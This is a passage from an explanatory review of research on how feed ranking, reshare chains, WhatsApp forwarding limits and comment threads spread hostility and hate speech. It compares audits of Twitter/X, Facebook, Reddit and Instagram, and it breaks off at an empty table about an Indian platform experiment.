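Facebook staff were particularly concerned about posts that travel through long chains of reshares. After several steps, readers may have no connection to the author and little idea where the post came from. Hagey and Horwitz reported that, in 2020, staff proposed removing the ranking's boost for posts likely to spread this way. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to adopt it if it noticeably reduced the company's measure of "meaningful social interactions".

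Iyer and Schroeder say that Facebook eventually stopped ranking political posts by predicted comments and reshares, and gave these predictions less weight in ranking other posts. Facebook had found that removing some rewards for engagement reduced reports of bullying, among other problems, but these reports do not measure hate speech.

Long reshare chains seem to be unusual. A 2024 study from the election project, which Iyer summarises, reconstructed how 12.1 million Facebook posts spread, each with at least 100 reshares. Most reached people close to the original source, often the followers of a large page. Misinformation, by contrast, tended to spread through longer chains, driven by a small minority of users, but it grew more slowly than other content. If hateful posts behave like Huang's coded examples on Bluesky, a limit on long chains would do little to stop them. It would have more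 effect on posts like Huang's explicit examples, but many of the people who reshared those were probably critics.

Hatred can spread on messaging apps through forwarding alone, without a ranked feed. Saha, Mathew and colleagues (2021), in *"Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate"*, studied thousands of public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics. They looked for "fear speech", messages that present a minority as a threat, such as a false warning that Muslims are plotting to take over a town. These messages tended to spread faster than others. Many contained little abusive language, so a toxicity classifier could easily miss them.

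WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages, but it can make all messages harder to forward. Suppose each forward to a chat reaches 10 new people, and 1% of readers pass the message on. If each forwarder sends it to 20 chats, it reaches 200 people, and an average of two of them forward it again, so the message keeps spreading. With a limit of five chats, that average falls to 0.5, and the message soon stops spreading. The limit is less strict in practice because a determined person can forward the same message again.

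In 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers had led to mob killings in India, WhatsApp stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in 2019. In April 2020 it reduced the limit to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded through a chain of at least five people. WhatsApp said the number of these messages then fell by 70%. This figure includes jokes, prayers and health advice, and encryption prevents WhatsApp from counting the hateful messages separately.

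## How do comment threads feed hostility?

Replies can spread hostility in two ways. Early insults in a thread can make later comments more hostile. Engagement-based ranking also treats a reply as a sign of interest, so someone who argues under a post may see more posts like it. The first process has good experimental support, but the evidence for the second is more recent and mostly indirect.

### How early comments affect later ones

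Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested whether a bad mood and hostile earlier comments make ordinary people behave worse. They paid 667 people in the United States $2 each to take a five-minute quiz and then join an online discussion. Some got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. The others got much harder questions and averaged 1.9. The researchers then told everyone how they compared with a supposed average of eight. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz had put people in a worse mood.

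Next, participants read an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 primaries, and each had to leave at least one comment. Some participants saw three mild comments already posted, while others saw three hostile ones, including one that called Clinton "a lying, abuse-enabling, soon-to-be felon". Two experts, who did not know which group each comment came from, labelled comments as trolling if they were offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger. The table shows the share of participants' comments labelled as trolling.

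| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Mild first comments | 35% | 49% |
| Hostile first comments | 47% | 68% |

The baseline of 35% is high partly because the definition of trolling included off-topic remarks, such as a prediction about another candidate. Participants also had to write something, whereas most readers of a real thread can stay silent. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how common trolling is. But because the researchers assigned people to the four groups without regard to their character, the differences between groups are good evidence that mood and earlier comments both affect trolling.

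The team found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website from 2012 and 2013. Here they counted a comment as trolling if readers had flagged it for breaking the rules. People with no earlier flags wrote 26% of the flagged comments. When readers had flagged the first comment in a discussion, they flagged 3.1% of later comments by other people, compared with 1.7% in similar discussions where the first comment wasn't flagged. The figure rose to 7.1% when readers had flagged all of the first three comments.

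The more flagged comments a chain of replies had, the more likely readers were to flag the next one. If none of the first four comments was flagged, a newcomer who wrote the fifth had a 2% chance of being flagged. The chance was 7% if one of the four was flagged and 49% if all four were. People who had already commented in the chain showed a similar trend and were even more likely to be flagged. Part of this may reflect how people report comments, since a reader annoyed enough to flag one insult may flag others nearby.

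Some of the effect seemed to persist when people moved to other discussions. Users who had just been flagged for the first time had a 4.6% chance of being flagged again on their next comment in another discussion, compared with 2.1% for similar users. Users who had never been flagged but had taken part in a chain where someone else was flagged had a 2.2% chance of being flagged on their next comment elsewhere, compared with 1.7% for similar users.

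Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict which comments readers would flag. They measured how often a model ranked a flagged comment above an unflagged one, where guessing would score 0.5. A model given only information about the preceding comments scored 0.74, and one given only the author's identity scored 0.66. The preceding comments therefore predicted trolling better than the author's identity did, although identity still helped.

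Evidence from Twitter also suggests that hostility extends beyond a few habitual trolls. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) analysed 1.18 million conversations that began with tweets by or about news outlets and American election candidates. Most of the toxicity came from many users who were each mildly or moderately toxic. The pattern of who replied to whom in the first ten replies helped predict whether a conversation would become toxic.

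The browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues is consistent with this, since people who saw fewer toxic posts and comments also wrote less toxic ones on Facebook and Twitter. But the extension hid posts as well as comments, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of threads from the effect of the rest of the feed. People may also adapt to the habits of a whole community. *From toxicity to conformity*, a study of Telegram groups, cites research in which online gamers had come to see toxic behaviour as normal. All of these studies measured trolling or toxicity, not hate speech.

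### Are long threads more toxic?

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of comment threads. It covers about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, starting with Usenet, a discussion system that predates the web. The researchers divided the comments into 25 collections by platform and topic. They scored the comments with Perspective API and counted those above 0.6 as toxic.

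In nearly all the collections, longer threads had a higher share of toxic comments. This was true of three of the four collections from Usenet, which had no engagement-based ranking, so the pattern can occur without it. The overall share of toxic comments varied, however. About 19% of news and politics comments on Voat, a largely unmoderated forum, were toxic, compared with 6% of comments on Facebook news pages.

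When Avalle and colleagues divided long threads into equal segments, the average share of toxic comments stayed roughly level from beginning to end. A simple calculation shows that this result and the finding that hostile comments encourage more of the same can both be true.

As an invented example, suppose a comment has a 5% chance of being hostile if the previous one was civil, and a 25% chance if the previous one was hostile. After a hostile comment, the chances for the next four are 25%, 10%, 7% and 6.4%, before settling at 6.25%. Every four hostile comments lead to about one extra hostile comment, but the thread does not keep getting worse. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) reports a similar decline on Reddit, where toxicity generally faded within two or three levels of replies.

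Real threads are more complicated than this. On CNN's website, 2.1% of comments in the second half of a discussion were flagged when the first comment had been flagged, compared with 1.3% when it hadn't. This may be because people respond to more than the latest comment, or because some articles provoke anger throughout. Even if the average stays flat, some threads could be getting worse while others calm down.

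Disagreement may make threads both longer and more hostile, which could explain the link between length and toxicity. Avalle and colleagues tested this in four datasets where they could estimate people's politics from the news outlets they liked or shared. Longer threads had a wider mix of political views and more toxicity. Toxicity also tended to be highest when people were commenting fastest. These are correlations, but they suggest that a thread's length can be a sign of conflict that began elsewhere.

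Thread length can also mislead researchers who label a whole thread toxic because of one comment. If 3% of comments are toxic at random, a thread of 10 comments has a 26% chance of containing at least one toxic comment, and a thread of 50 has a 78% chance. Avalle and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the share of toxic comments. When they shuffled the toxicity labels among comments, the link between toxicity and thread length almost always disappeared.

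The link between thread length and toxicity varies in strength by site and sample. On GitHub, where programmers work on shared code, an early study found a median of 11 comments in toxic threads and 6 in others. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found a considerably weaker link in a much larger sample.

Evidence is also mixed on whether toxicity drives people away. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that toxic conversations on Twitter were longer than others, but that the most toxic of these had fewer tweets, possibly because they put people off. In Avalle and colleagues' data, participation fell at a similar rate in toxic and non-toxic threads. Neither result includes people who read a thread and decided not to join, such as a Muslim reader who closes it after finding slurs at the top.

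Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, examined nearly 500 million comments posted on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, people on both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The relationship between toxicity and thread length can therefore stay steady even when individuals' behaviour changes a lot.

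### Which comments appear first?

If the first comments people read affect what they write, the order of comments matters. Suppose a local news story has two comments below it. "The council should publish the costs" has 40 more upvotes than downvotes, and 3 replies. "Only idiots live on that estate" has 15 more downvotes than upvotes, and 60 replies, most of them angry. Sorting by votes puts the comment about costs first, while sorting by replies puts the insult first and encourages more people to answer it. Sorting by time puts the oldest or newest comment first, regardless of its content.

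The evidence is more favourable to sorting by votes. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, only 36% of the votes on the three hostile comments were upvotes, compared with 90% for the mild ones. Sorting by votes would probably have moved the hostile comments down. Avalle and colleagues found that likes did not increase with toxicity among comments above their cut-off of 0.6. However, neither study compared ways of sorting.

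Comments can also affect the position of the whole post. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited r/popular in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*. This Reddit feed ranks posts from across the site and shows them to everyone in the same order. They recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023, then analysed 10,000 of the posts. They called comments "undesired" if a classifier scored them as toxic or someone, presumably a moderator, had removed them. Undesired comments typically made up about 19% of a post's comments.

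To estimate cause and effect, the researchers matched posts with similar titles, ages, positions and comment histories. More than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes gave a post about 11% higher odds of moving up the feed and about 12% lower odds of moving down. A higher share of undesired comments had no meaningful effect on whether posts moved up or down. The main exception was near the top of the feed, where posts with at least 31% undesired comments had 13% higher odds of remaining in the top ten.

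A post's position in turn influenced the comments it received. Moving up at least one place brought 8% more comments and about 9% more undesired ones, so a higher position increased the number of hostile comments but hardly changed their share of the total.

The audit suggests that Reddit's ranking rewarded activity, whatever its tone, and did little to reward hostility itself. An insulting headline can still help a post if it starts an argument that doubles the number of comments, because the extra comments help the post stay visible and attract more. Insults that drive people away don't help a post in this way.

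Chan and colleagues also found signs that hostile comments in a thread lead to more hostile comments. After adjusting for overall activity, they found that a post received 84% more undesired comments over the next two minutes when the share of undesired comments was twice as high. Some topics attract abuse all day, which could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence of contagion than an experiment would be.

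### Arguing with posts on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether X's ranking favours posts that match people's values, and whether replies might explain any mismatch. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and installed a browser extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

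The Following feed showed posts from the accounts a person followed. The researchers compared it with the For You feed to estimate which values in a post made X's ranking more likely to pick it. They then calculated how closely the order of each person's values matched the order of the values the ranking favoured. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. They made similar comparisons for the posts people engaged with.

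| Values compared with people's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured by X's ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Favoured by X's ranking, in a repeat study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What people thought the ranking favoured | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| In posts people liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| In posts people reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| In posts people replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. But how the algorithm ranked those accounts' posts was slightly negatively correlated with people's values (−0.150 overall). This mismatch was larger for Democrats in both studies. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero, and it was slightly positive in the repeat study.

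Replies might explain this. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Replies were only 6.8% of participants' engagement, but X gave them much more weight than likes (27 times as much in the code it published in 2023). Epstein and colleagues suggest that by arguing with posts, Democrats may have caused the ranking to show them more posts like those, which gave them more to argue with.

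The study cannot show that this happened. The researchers observed people's feeds without changing anything and recorded engagement in the 24 hours after collecting them. They therefore know what kinds of posts people replied to, but not whether the replies changed what came next. The analysis of personal engagement is also based on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65, too few to compare the parties precisely.

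The party gap could have another cause. Across the sample, the ranking promoted posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. If those preferences fit Republicans' values better, the gap could arise even if nobody's replies affected their own feed. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across X also matched Republicans' values better. 404 Media quotes Epstein as saying that there may be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may be more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

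A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. For example, X could stop using replies to personalise feeds for half of a group of users, then compare the two halves several weeks later. Epstein and colleagues say that future research needs to test the proposed loop causally.

Some accounts of the study claim more than its results support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own announcement, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite. News reports described the favoured posts as "ragebait", or posts designed to make people angry, but the study did not measure anger, toxicity or hate speech. A reader's values could conflict with a polite post praising tradition yet fit an insult aimed at the other party.

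The data also cover only posts from accounts people followed. Posts from other accounts, which X's ranking can add to the For You feed, could be more hostile or less so. The feeds date from 2024, before X rebuilt its ranking system.

### X's boost for friends' posts

On 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait. He said that in July X had given this prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that the change had reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

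The code X published that August has a smaller boost than "15x" suggests. When the post comes from a friend, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, or four times the usual weight. Bier may have been referring loosely to the added 15, or the live system may have used different numbers in July.

In the invented example from earlier, the photograph of a village bridge scored about 0.04 without the boost, and the insult to a party's voters scored about 0.14. If only the person who posted the photograph counts as a friend, a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.15 to the photograph's score, raising it to about 0.19 and placing it above the insult. The insult's score stays the same, but it may no longer appear in the feed.

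If both authors are friends, the insult gains more. Its 6% chance of a reply adds 0.90, raising its score to about 1.04, more than five times the bridge's. The boost could therefore reduce arguments with strangers while making arguments between friends more prominent.

That trade may still reduce hostility overall. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic replies on Twitter were more likely to come from people who had no connection to the original poster and few friends in common. Moving friends' posts up should lead to fewer such replies, although the finding doesn't show how large the reduction would be.

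A fourfold weight could still produce a drop to a tenth, because the feed shows only the highest-scoring posts and a modest change in scores can push out a whole class of them. But Bier did not explain how X defined or counted ragebait, and X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter described a feed still full of right-leaning trolls, but that is one person's experience. No outside measurement of the drop appears to be public, and checking it would require recordings of the same people's feeds from before and after July 2026.

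## Does ranking show people more hostile content than a neutral feed would?

Audits of ranking usually compare a ranked feed with posts from the accounts the same person follows. Three audits of Twitter and X have made this comparison, and all found more hostile content in the ranked feed. A large experiment on Facebook found the same for uncivil posts. The newest tests looked for antisemitic posts on Instagram but had no other feed for comparison.

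### Twitter users rate their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so nobody could read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

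Participants then rated about 20 tweets each, with the two feeds mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards a political out-group and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets' ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings typically vary.

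| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Out-group hostility | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

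Of the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed, 46% expressed out-group hostility, compared with 38% in the chronological feed, a relative increase of 21%. For anger, the figures were 62% and 52%, a relative increase of 19%.

Readers could have mistaken ordinary disagreement for hostility, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets. The results were similar. The reader's political opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets the ranking chose, compared with 11% of those in the chronological feed, so the ranking was not hiding the other side.

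Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, but participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly more wanted overall than the chronological ones. They wanted political tweets from the ranked feed less than those from the chronological feed.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then tried a different ranking on the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The researchers built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

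Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, partisanship and out-group hostility. But almost all of the reduction came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, such as Democrats insulting Republicans in a Democrat's feed, remained about as common. This made the feed more pleasant to read but closer to an echo chamber. It did not significantly change how participants felt about either side.

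The researchers avoided much of this problem by putting the tweet without out-group hostility first when two tweets tied. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so the rule could apply often.

The exercise drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected half of them. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, which might include more civil tweets from the other side that people would be happy to see.

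The main comparison has limits too. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more often Democrats, and the study captured their feeds at single moments. Ranking also influenced the chronological feed, because people find accounts to follow through ranked feeds and users may have learned to write posts that rank well. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison could understate the ranking's total effect.

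### Feeds donated by French volunteers

In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) recorded what people saw during ordinary use. Volunteers installed an extension that saved the tweets on their desktop screens, and in return they received a report on the political diversity of their feeds. They had heard about the project in the French press, on the radio or through Twitter advertisements.

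The researchers used Detoxify to find toxic tweets, meaning insults, threats and obscenities. About 2.2% of the tweets published by the accounts that participants followed were toxic. In January and early February 2023, the share in participants' feeds was 48.7% higher (95% confidence interval 37.6% to 60.8%), or about 3.3%. That is one extra toxic tweet in every 93. In the preceding month, with 101 participants, the share was 32.0% higher.

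The baseline here is everything the followed accounts published during the period, whereas a chronological feed shows only what they posted shortly before the person logged in. If some of those accounts are ruder late at night, when most of their followers are asleep, the two baselines will differ.

Bouchaud and colleagues also left out retweets and tweets from accounts that participants did not follow, which together made up about 37% of their feeds. The 48.7% figure therefore reflects only how Twitter chose among tweets by followed accounts. It is a cleaner test of selection than a comparison of whole feeds, but it doesn't cover toxic tweets from strangers.

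The amplification varied a lot between participants, and some saw more than twice the share of toxic tweets that their followed accounts had published. The amount of amplification did not correlate significantly with how toxic those accounts were, so someone who followed mostly polite people could get as large a proportional increase as someone who followed abusive ones.

Engagement may partly explain this. Across Twitter, toxic tweets received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, and only 10% to 20% fewer retweets and quotes. However, the tweets with the highest reply rates hardly appeared in participants' feeds. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest this is because Twitter stops recommending popular tweets after a while to make room for new ones.

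The participants were volunteers who used Twitter on a computer, so they don't represent all users. But their politics resembled those of a random sample of French users, judging by the accounts they followed.

### Artificial users on X

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. Older sock puppets followed fixed scripts, such as liking every tenth post. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) instead used the language model GPT-4o to operate 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

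The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, ethnicity, education and political outlook drawn from census and survey data. Eighty accounts shared each persona. The model first chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes each time, four times on the ranked For You feed and four on the chronological Following feed. For each post, it decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Together, the accounts viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

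In the table, "toxic" posts are those that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. "Polarising" posts are those a language model classified as setting social, political, religious, sexual or racial groups against each other in moral terms. Amplification compares the For You feed with the Following feed.

| Content | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts (95% interval) | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
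|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4% to 69.7%) | +80.3% | no clear change |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7% to 41.6%) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Politically right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8% to 31.9%) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Politically left-leaning | 6.5% | no clear change | no clear change | −17.0% |

Overall, toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 in every 100. The increase was concentrated among left-leaning accounts, so this average describes neither political group well. Ranking did not amplify toxic posts for right-leaning accounts, but they may still have seen many. If the accounts they followed already posted a lot of them, there was less room for a proportional increase.

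With real volunteers, it is hard to tell whether their politics or their feed came first, because the two influence each other over years. The researchers avoided this problem by using artificial users, or personas, and fixing each one's politics before it saw any posts. They also gave otherwise identical personas different ages, genders or locations on their profiles. Averaged over all personas, these changes had no reliable effect on the amount of toxic content that ranking added, although the effects differed from one persona to another.

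The same design can also mislead, because GPT-4o may not behave like the people it imitates. If it opens the replies under offensive posts more often than the real progressives it is imitating, X will recommend more such posts. The researchers also instructed the model to interact at least once in every five posts, while many people only scroll. All the accounts were new, so X had little history on which to base its recommendations.

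Because the accounts could not reply, quote or repost, the 80% figure for left-leaning accounts cannot come from their own arguments with posts. Epstein and colleagues suggested that such arguments might be how Democrats end up with feeds that clash with their values. The figure could still reflect other people's replies, or the model's tendency to open replies to posts it evaluated negatively.

The chronological feed was not a fully independent baseline, because each persona followed accounts that X had suggested. The For You feed also includes posts from strangers, so the audit measured the combined effect of recommending strangers and ranking posts. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the weeks around an election are an unusual time for politics on X.

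### The chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

The research project that removed reshares from some Facebook feeds in 2020 also tested chronological feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues randomly assigned consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to the usual ranking or to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The test ran for the same three months as the reshare test, before and after the presidential election.

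According to Iyer, the chronological feed on Facebook cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. If that refers to uncivil content's share of the feed, the share was nearly twice as high in the ranked feed. Posts containing slurs also became less common in the chronological feed. The researchers reported no such reduction for Instagram.

Facebook's chronological feed was more polite but less reliable, with the share of content from untrustworthy sources rising by more than two-thirds. Political content also increased, as did posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

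People given the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms. Amplification compares the proportions of toxic posts in the two feeds, so it doesn't account for how many posts people read. In an invented example, someone might read 200 posts a day in a ranked feed where 5.4% are toxic, or 160 in a chronological feed where 3.9% are. They would see about 10.8 toxic posts a day in the ranked feed and 6.2 in the chronological feed. The proportion is 38% higher in the ranked feed, but the number of toxic posts is 73% higher.

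After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their hostility towards the other party. This doesn't contradict the Twitter study, in which participants felt worse about the other side immediately after reading particular tweets. Those feelings may fade, or the test may have been too short to change attitudes, as with the reshare experiment.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

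Facebook changed its ranking while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company introduced 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group's feed therefore differed from Facebook's usual one, and the original paper did not report this.

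Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate set of Facebook data. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. A substantial part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological feed in this respect might therefore have been temporary. They could not say exactly how much, because they defined untrustworthy sources differently and the public does not know when most of the changes took effect.

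Courthouse News reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

This dispute concerns misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues did not measure incivility. If the emergency measures also reduced hostile posts in the ranked feed, the usual ranking would have shown even more of them relative to the chronological feed. The measures therefore cast more doubt on the finding about untrustworthy sources than on the one about uncivil posts. They also show that a result can quickly become outdated, since a company can change its ranking without telling anyone.

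### Fresh accounts on Instagram

In November 2026, the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, described a much smaller test in *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. The group reported that its staff opened a new account, followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first, which was AI-generated, appeared to show Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, antisemitic content filled nearly the whole feed.

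The online magazine Futurism tried similar searches. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, describes a decoy account whose search results had antisemitic videos near the top and whose feed was more hateful the next day. She started again with a new account for *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026) and searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism".

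The first results were mixed and included a travel video about beautiful synagogues. Harrison Dupré tapped on some of the antisemitic posts and looked through several accounts that shared them, but did not like or follow anything. Antisemitic posts reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Instagram then added racist, Islamophobic and misogynistic videos.

Meta told Futurism that the Nexus Project's report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had remained steady since 2025. It also objected that opening an account to engage with such content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case".

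Meta's objection has some force. Harrison Dupré's taps signaled an interest in antisemitic posts, and the Nexus Project's account watched a series of antisemitic videos. Neither test shows what happens to someone who searches for "synagogue" and watches only the travel video. But people search for these words for ordinary reasons, and a teenager doing homework on Judaism might well tap on a shocking video out of curiosity. The tests show that a brief interest can fill a feed with hatred, even without likes or follows.

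Meta's prevalence figure does not rule this out, because it is an average over all views. If one account in 10,000 had a feed that was 90% hateful and viewed as many posts as the others, it would add 0.009 percentage points to the average. The company also loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025, so the rate of violations could stay steady even if users saw more hateful posts that the rules now allow. Meta says it has not removed any protections specific to antisemitism.

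The tests cannot measure amplification. A chronological feed for the Nexus Project's account would have contained only Instagram's own posts, presumably none of them antisemitic, so the amplification formula would require dividing by zero. A better comparison would use other new accounts that search for different terms, such as "church" or "mosque", or that tap only on harmless results. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Instagram recommends antisemitic posts more readily than other posts that have received the same attention.

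The small number of accounts is another problem. Even if all three accounts end up with antisemitic feeds, the true share among accounts used the same way could plausibly be as low as 37%. Adding accounts would narrow that range, but it would not show how many real people use Instagram that way.

Earlier tests by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, have similar limits. Pierre's *Instagram Directs Health and Fitness Enthusiasts to Nazi Content, New Study Says* describes two case studies in which testers browsed self-improvement content from new accounts and had feeds full of antisemitic posts within days. J-Wire's *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* reports that some of these posts appeared in the first session, when Instagram had little data on the account. Such early recommendations are less likely to result from the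 tester's behaviour, but the tests covered only two accounts.

The same group also sampled 1,960 videos from Instagram accounts that post short clips. *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral* (Lempkowicz, 2026) reports that 92 of the videos were antisemitic and that these were nearly seven times as likely as the others to be among an account's most-viewed videos. Like share counts, view counts show what was popular, but not whether ranking amplified it.

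### Toxic speech and hate speech

The table sets the tests side by side.

| Test | Whose feeds | Baseline | Content measured | Ranked feed compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 American Twitter users, 2023 | Ten newest tweets from followed accounts | Out-group hostility in political tweets, judged by readers | +21% |
| Bouchaud and colleagues | French volunteers on Twitter, 2023 | All tweets by followed accounts | Toxic speech | +49% |
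| Morosini and colleagues | 1,120 artificial accounts on X, 2024 | Chronological feed | Toxic speech | +39% |
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting American Facebook users, 2020 | Chronological feed | Uncivil content | Nearly twice as much |
| Nexus Project and Harrison Dupré | A few new Instagram accounts, 2026 | None | Antisemitic content | Unknown |

The evidence that ranking shows people more hostile content is strongest for Twitter and X. Studies using ordinary readers, donated feeds and artificial accounts all found more hostility in the ranked feed. These methods have different weaknesses, so separate errors are unlikely to explain the shared result. The size of the difference is less certain because the studies used different baselines and measured different things.

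These results describe the rankings of 2023 and 2024. X has since rebuilt its system and changed how it rewards replies, so the current amplification could be larger or smaller. The Facebook evidence comes from one large, well-designed experiment, but it is six years old and Facebook has since changed its ranking. Researchers have not established that Instagram's ranking amplifies toxic speech. Other experiments have used different comparisons, such as randomly chosen posts in India and a ranking on Bluesky that researchers built to imitate those of large platforms (Northwestern University, 2026).

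None of the audits with a baseline measured hate speech directly. The fall in slurs on Facebook is the closest evidence, but people sometimes use slurs in a friendly way, and much hate speech contains no slurs. The "polarising" posts on X could include attacks on a religion's followers, but also attacks on a party or complaints about discrimination.

Ranking might affect hate speech differently from toxic speech. Platforms apply stricter rules to hateful posts than to rude ones, particularly when recommending posts to strangers, so a ranked feed could contain more insults than a neutral feed but no more hate. Hateful posts might instead gain more than ordinary insults, as they did among people who opened comments in the survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues.

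A toxicity classifier can't answer this question, and amplification would be hard to measure even with a good hate speech classifier because hateful posts are so rare. If they made up 0.7% of the baseline feed, a classifier that correctly labeled 95% of hateful posts and 95% of harmless ones would measure a true amplification of 39% as only about 4%.

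## How much is due to users and moderation rather than ranking?

A ranking algorithm can only promote posts that somebody wrote and the platform left online, and it learns what to promote from users' behavior. People who doubt that ranking is the main cause of hostile feeds argue that some users want hostile posts and will find them anywhere, that a few aggressive people write most of them, and that platforms remove too little. Audits that compare ranked feeds with chronological ones cannot settle this, because a chronological feed already reflects users' tastes through the accounts they chose to follow.

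### Random posts for two million people

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, avoided this problem with an experiment on a TikTok-like Indian platform, given the pseudonym TipTop. Its roughly 200 million users mostly look at posts from strangers and forward the ones they like to WhatsApp. In February 2023, TipTop replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts, while about 6 million others kept the usual ranking. Users had accepted such tests in the terms of service and did not know they were in one, so the sample did not depend on volunteers.

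The main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users who read Hindi. Kalra counted a post as toxic if its text scored above 0.2 on Perspective API. This low cut-off catches more of the rare toxic posts but also counts milder ones as toxic. The table compares all users with the 20% whose feeds were least toxic before the experiment and the 20% whose feeds were most toxic.

| | All users | Least toxic fifth | Most toxic fifth |
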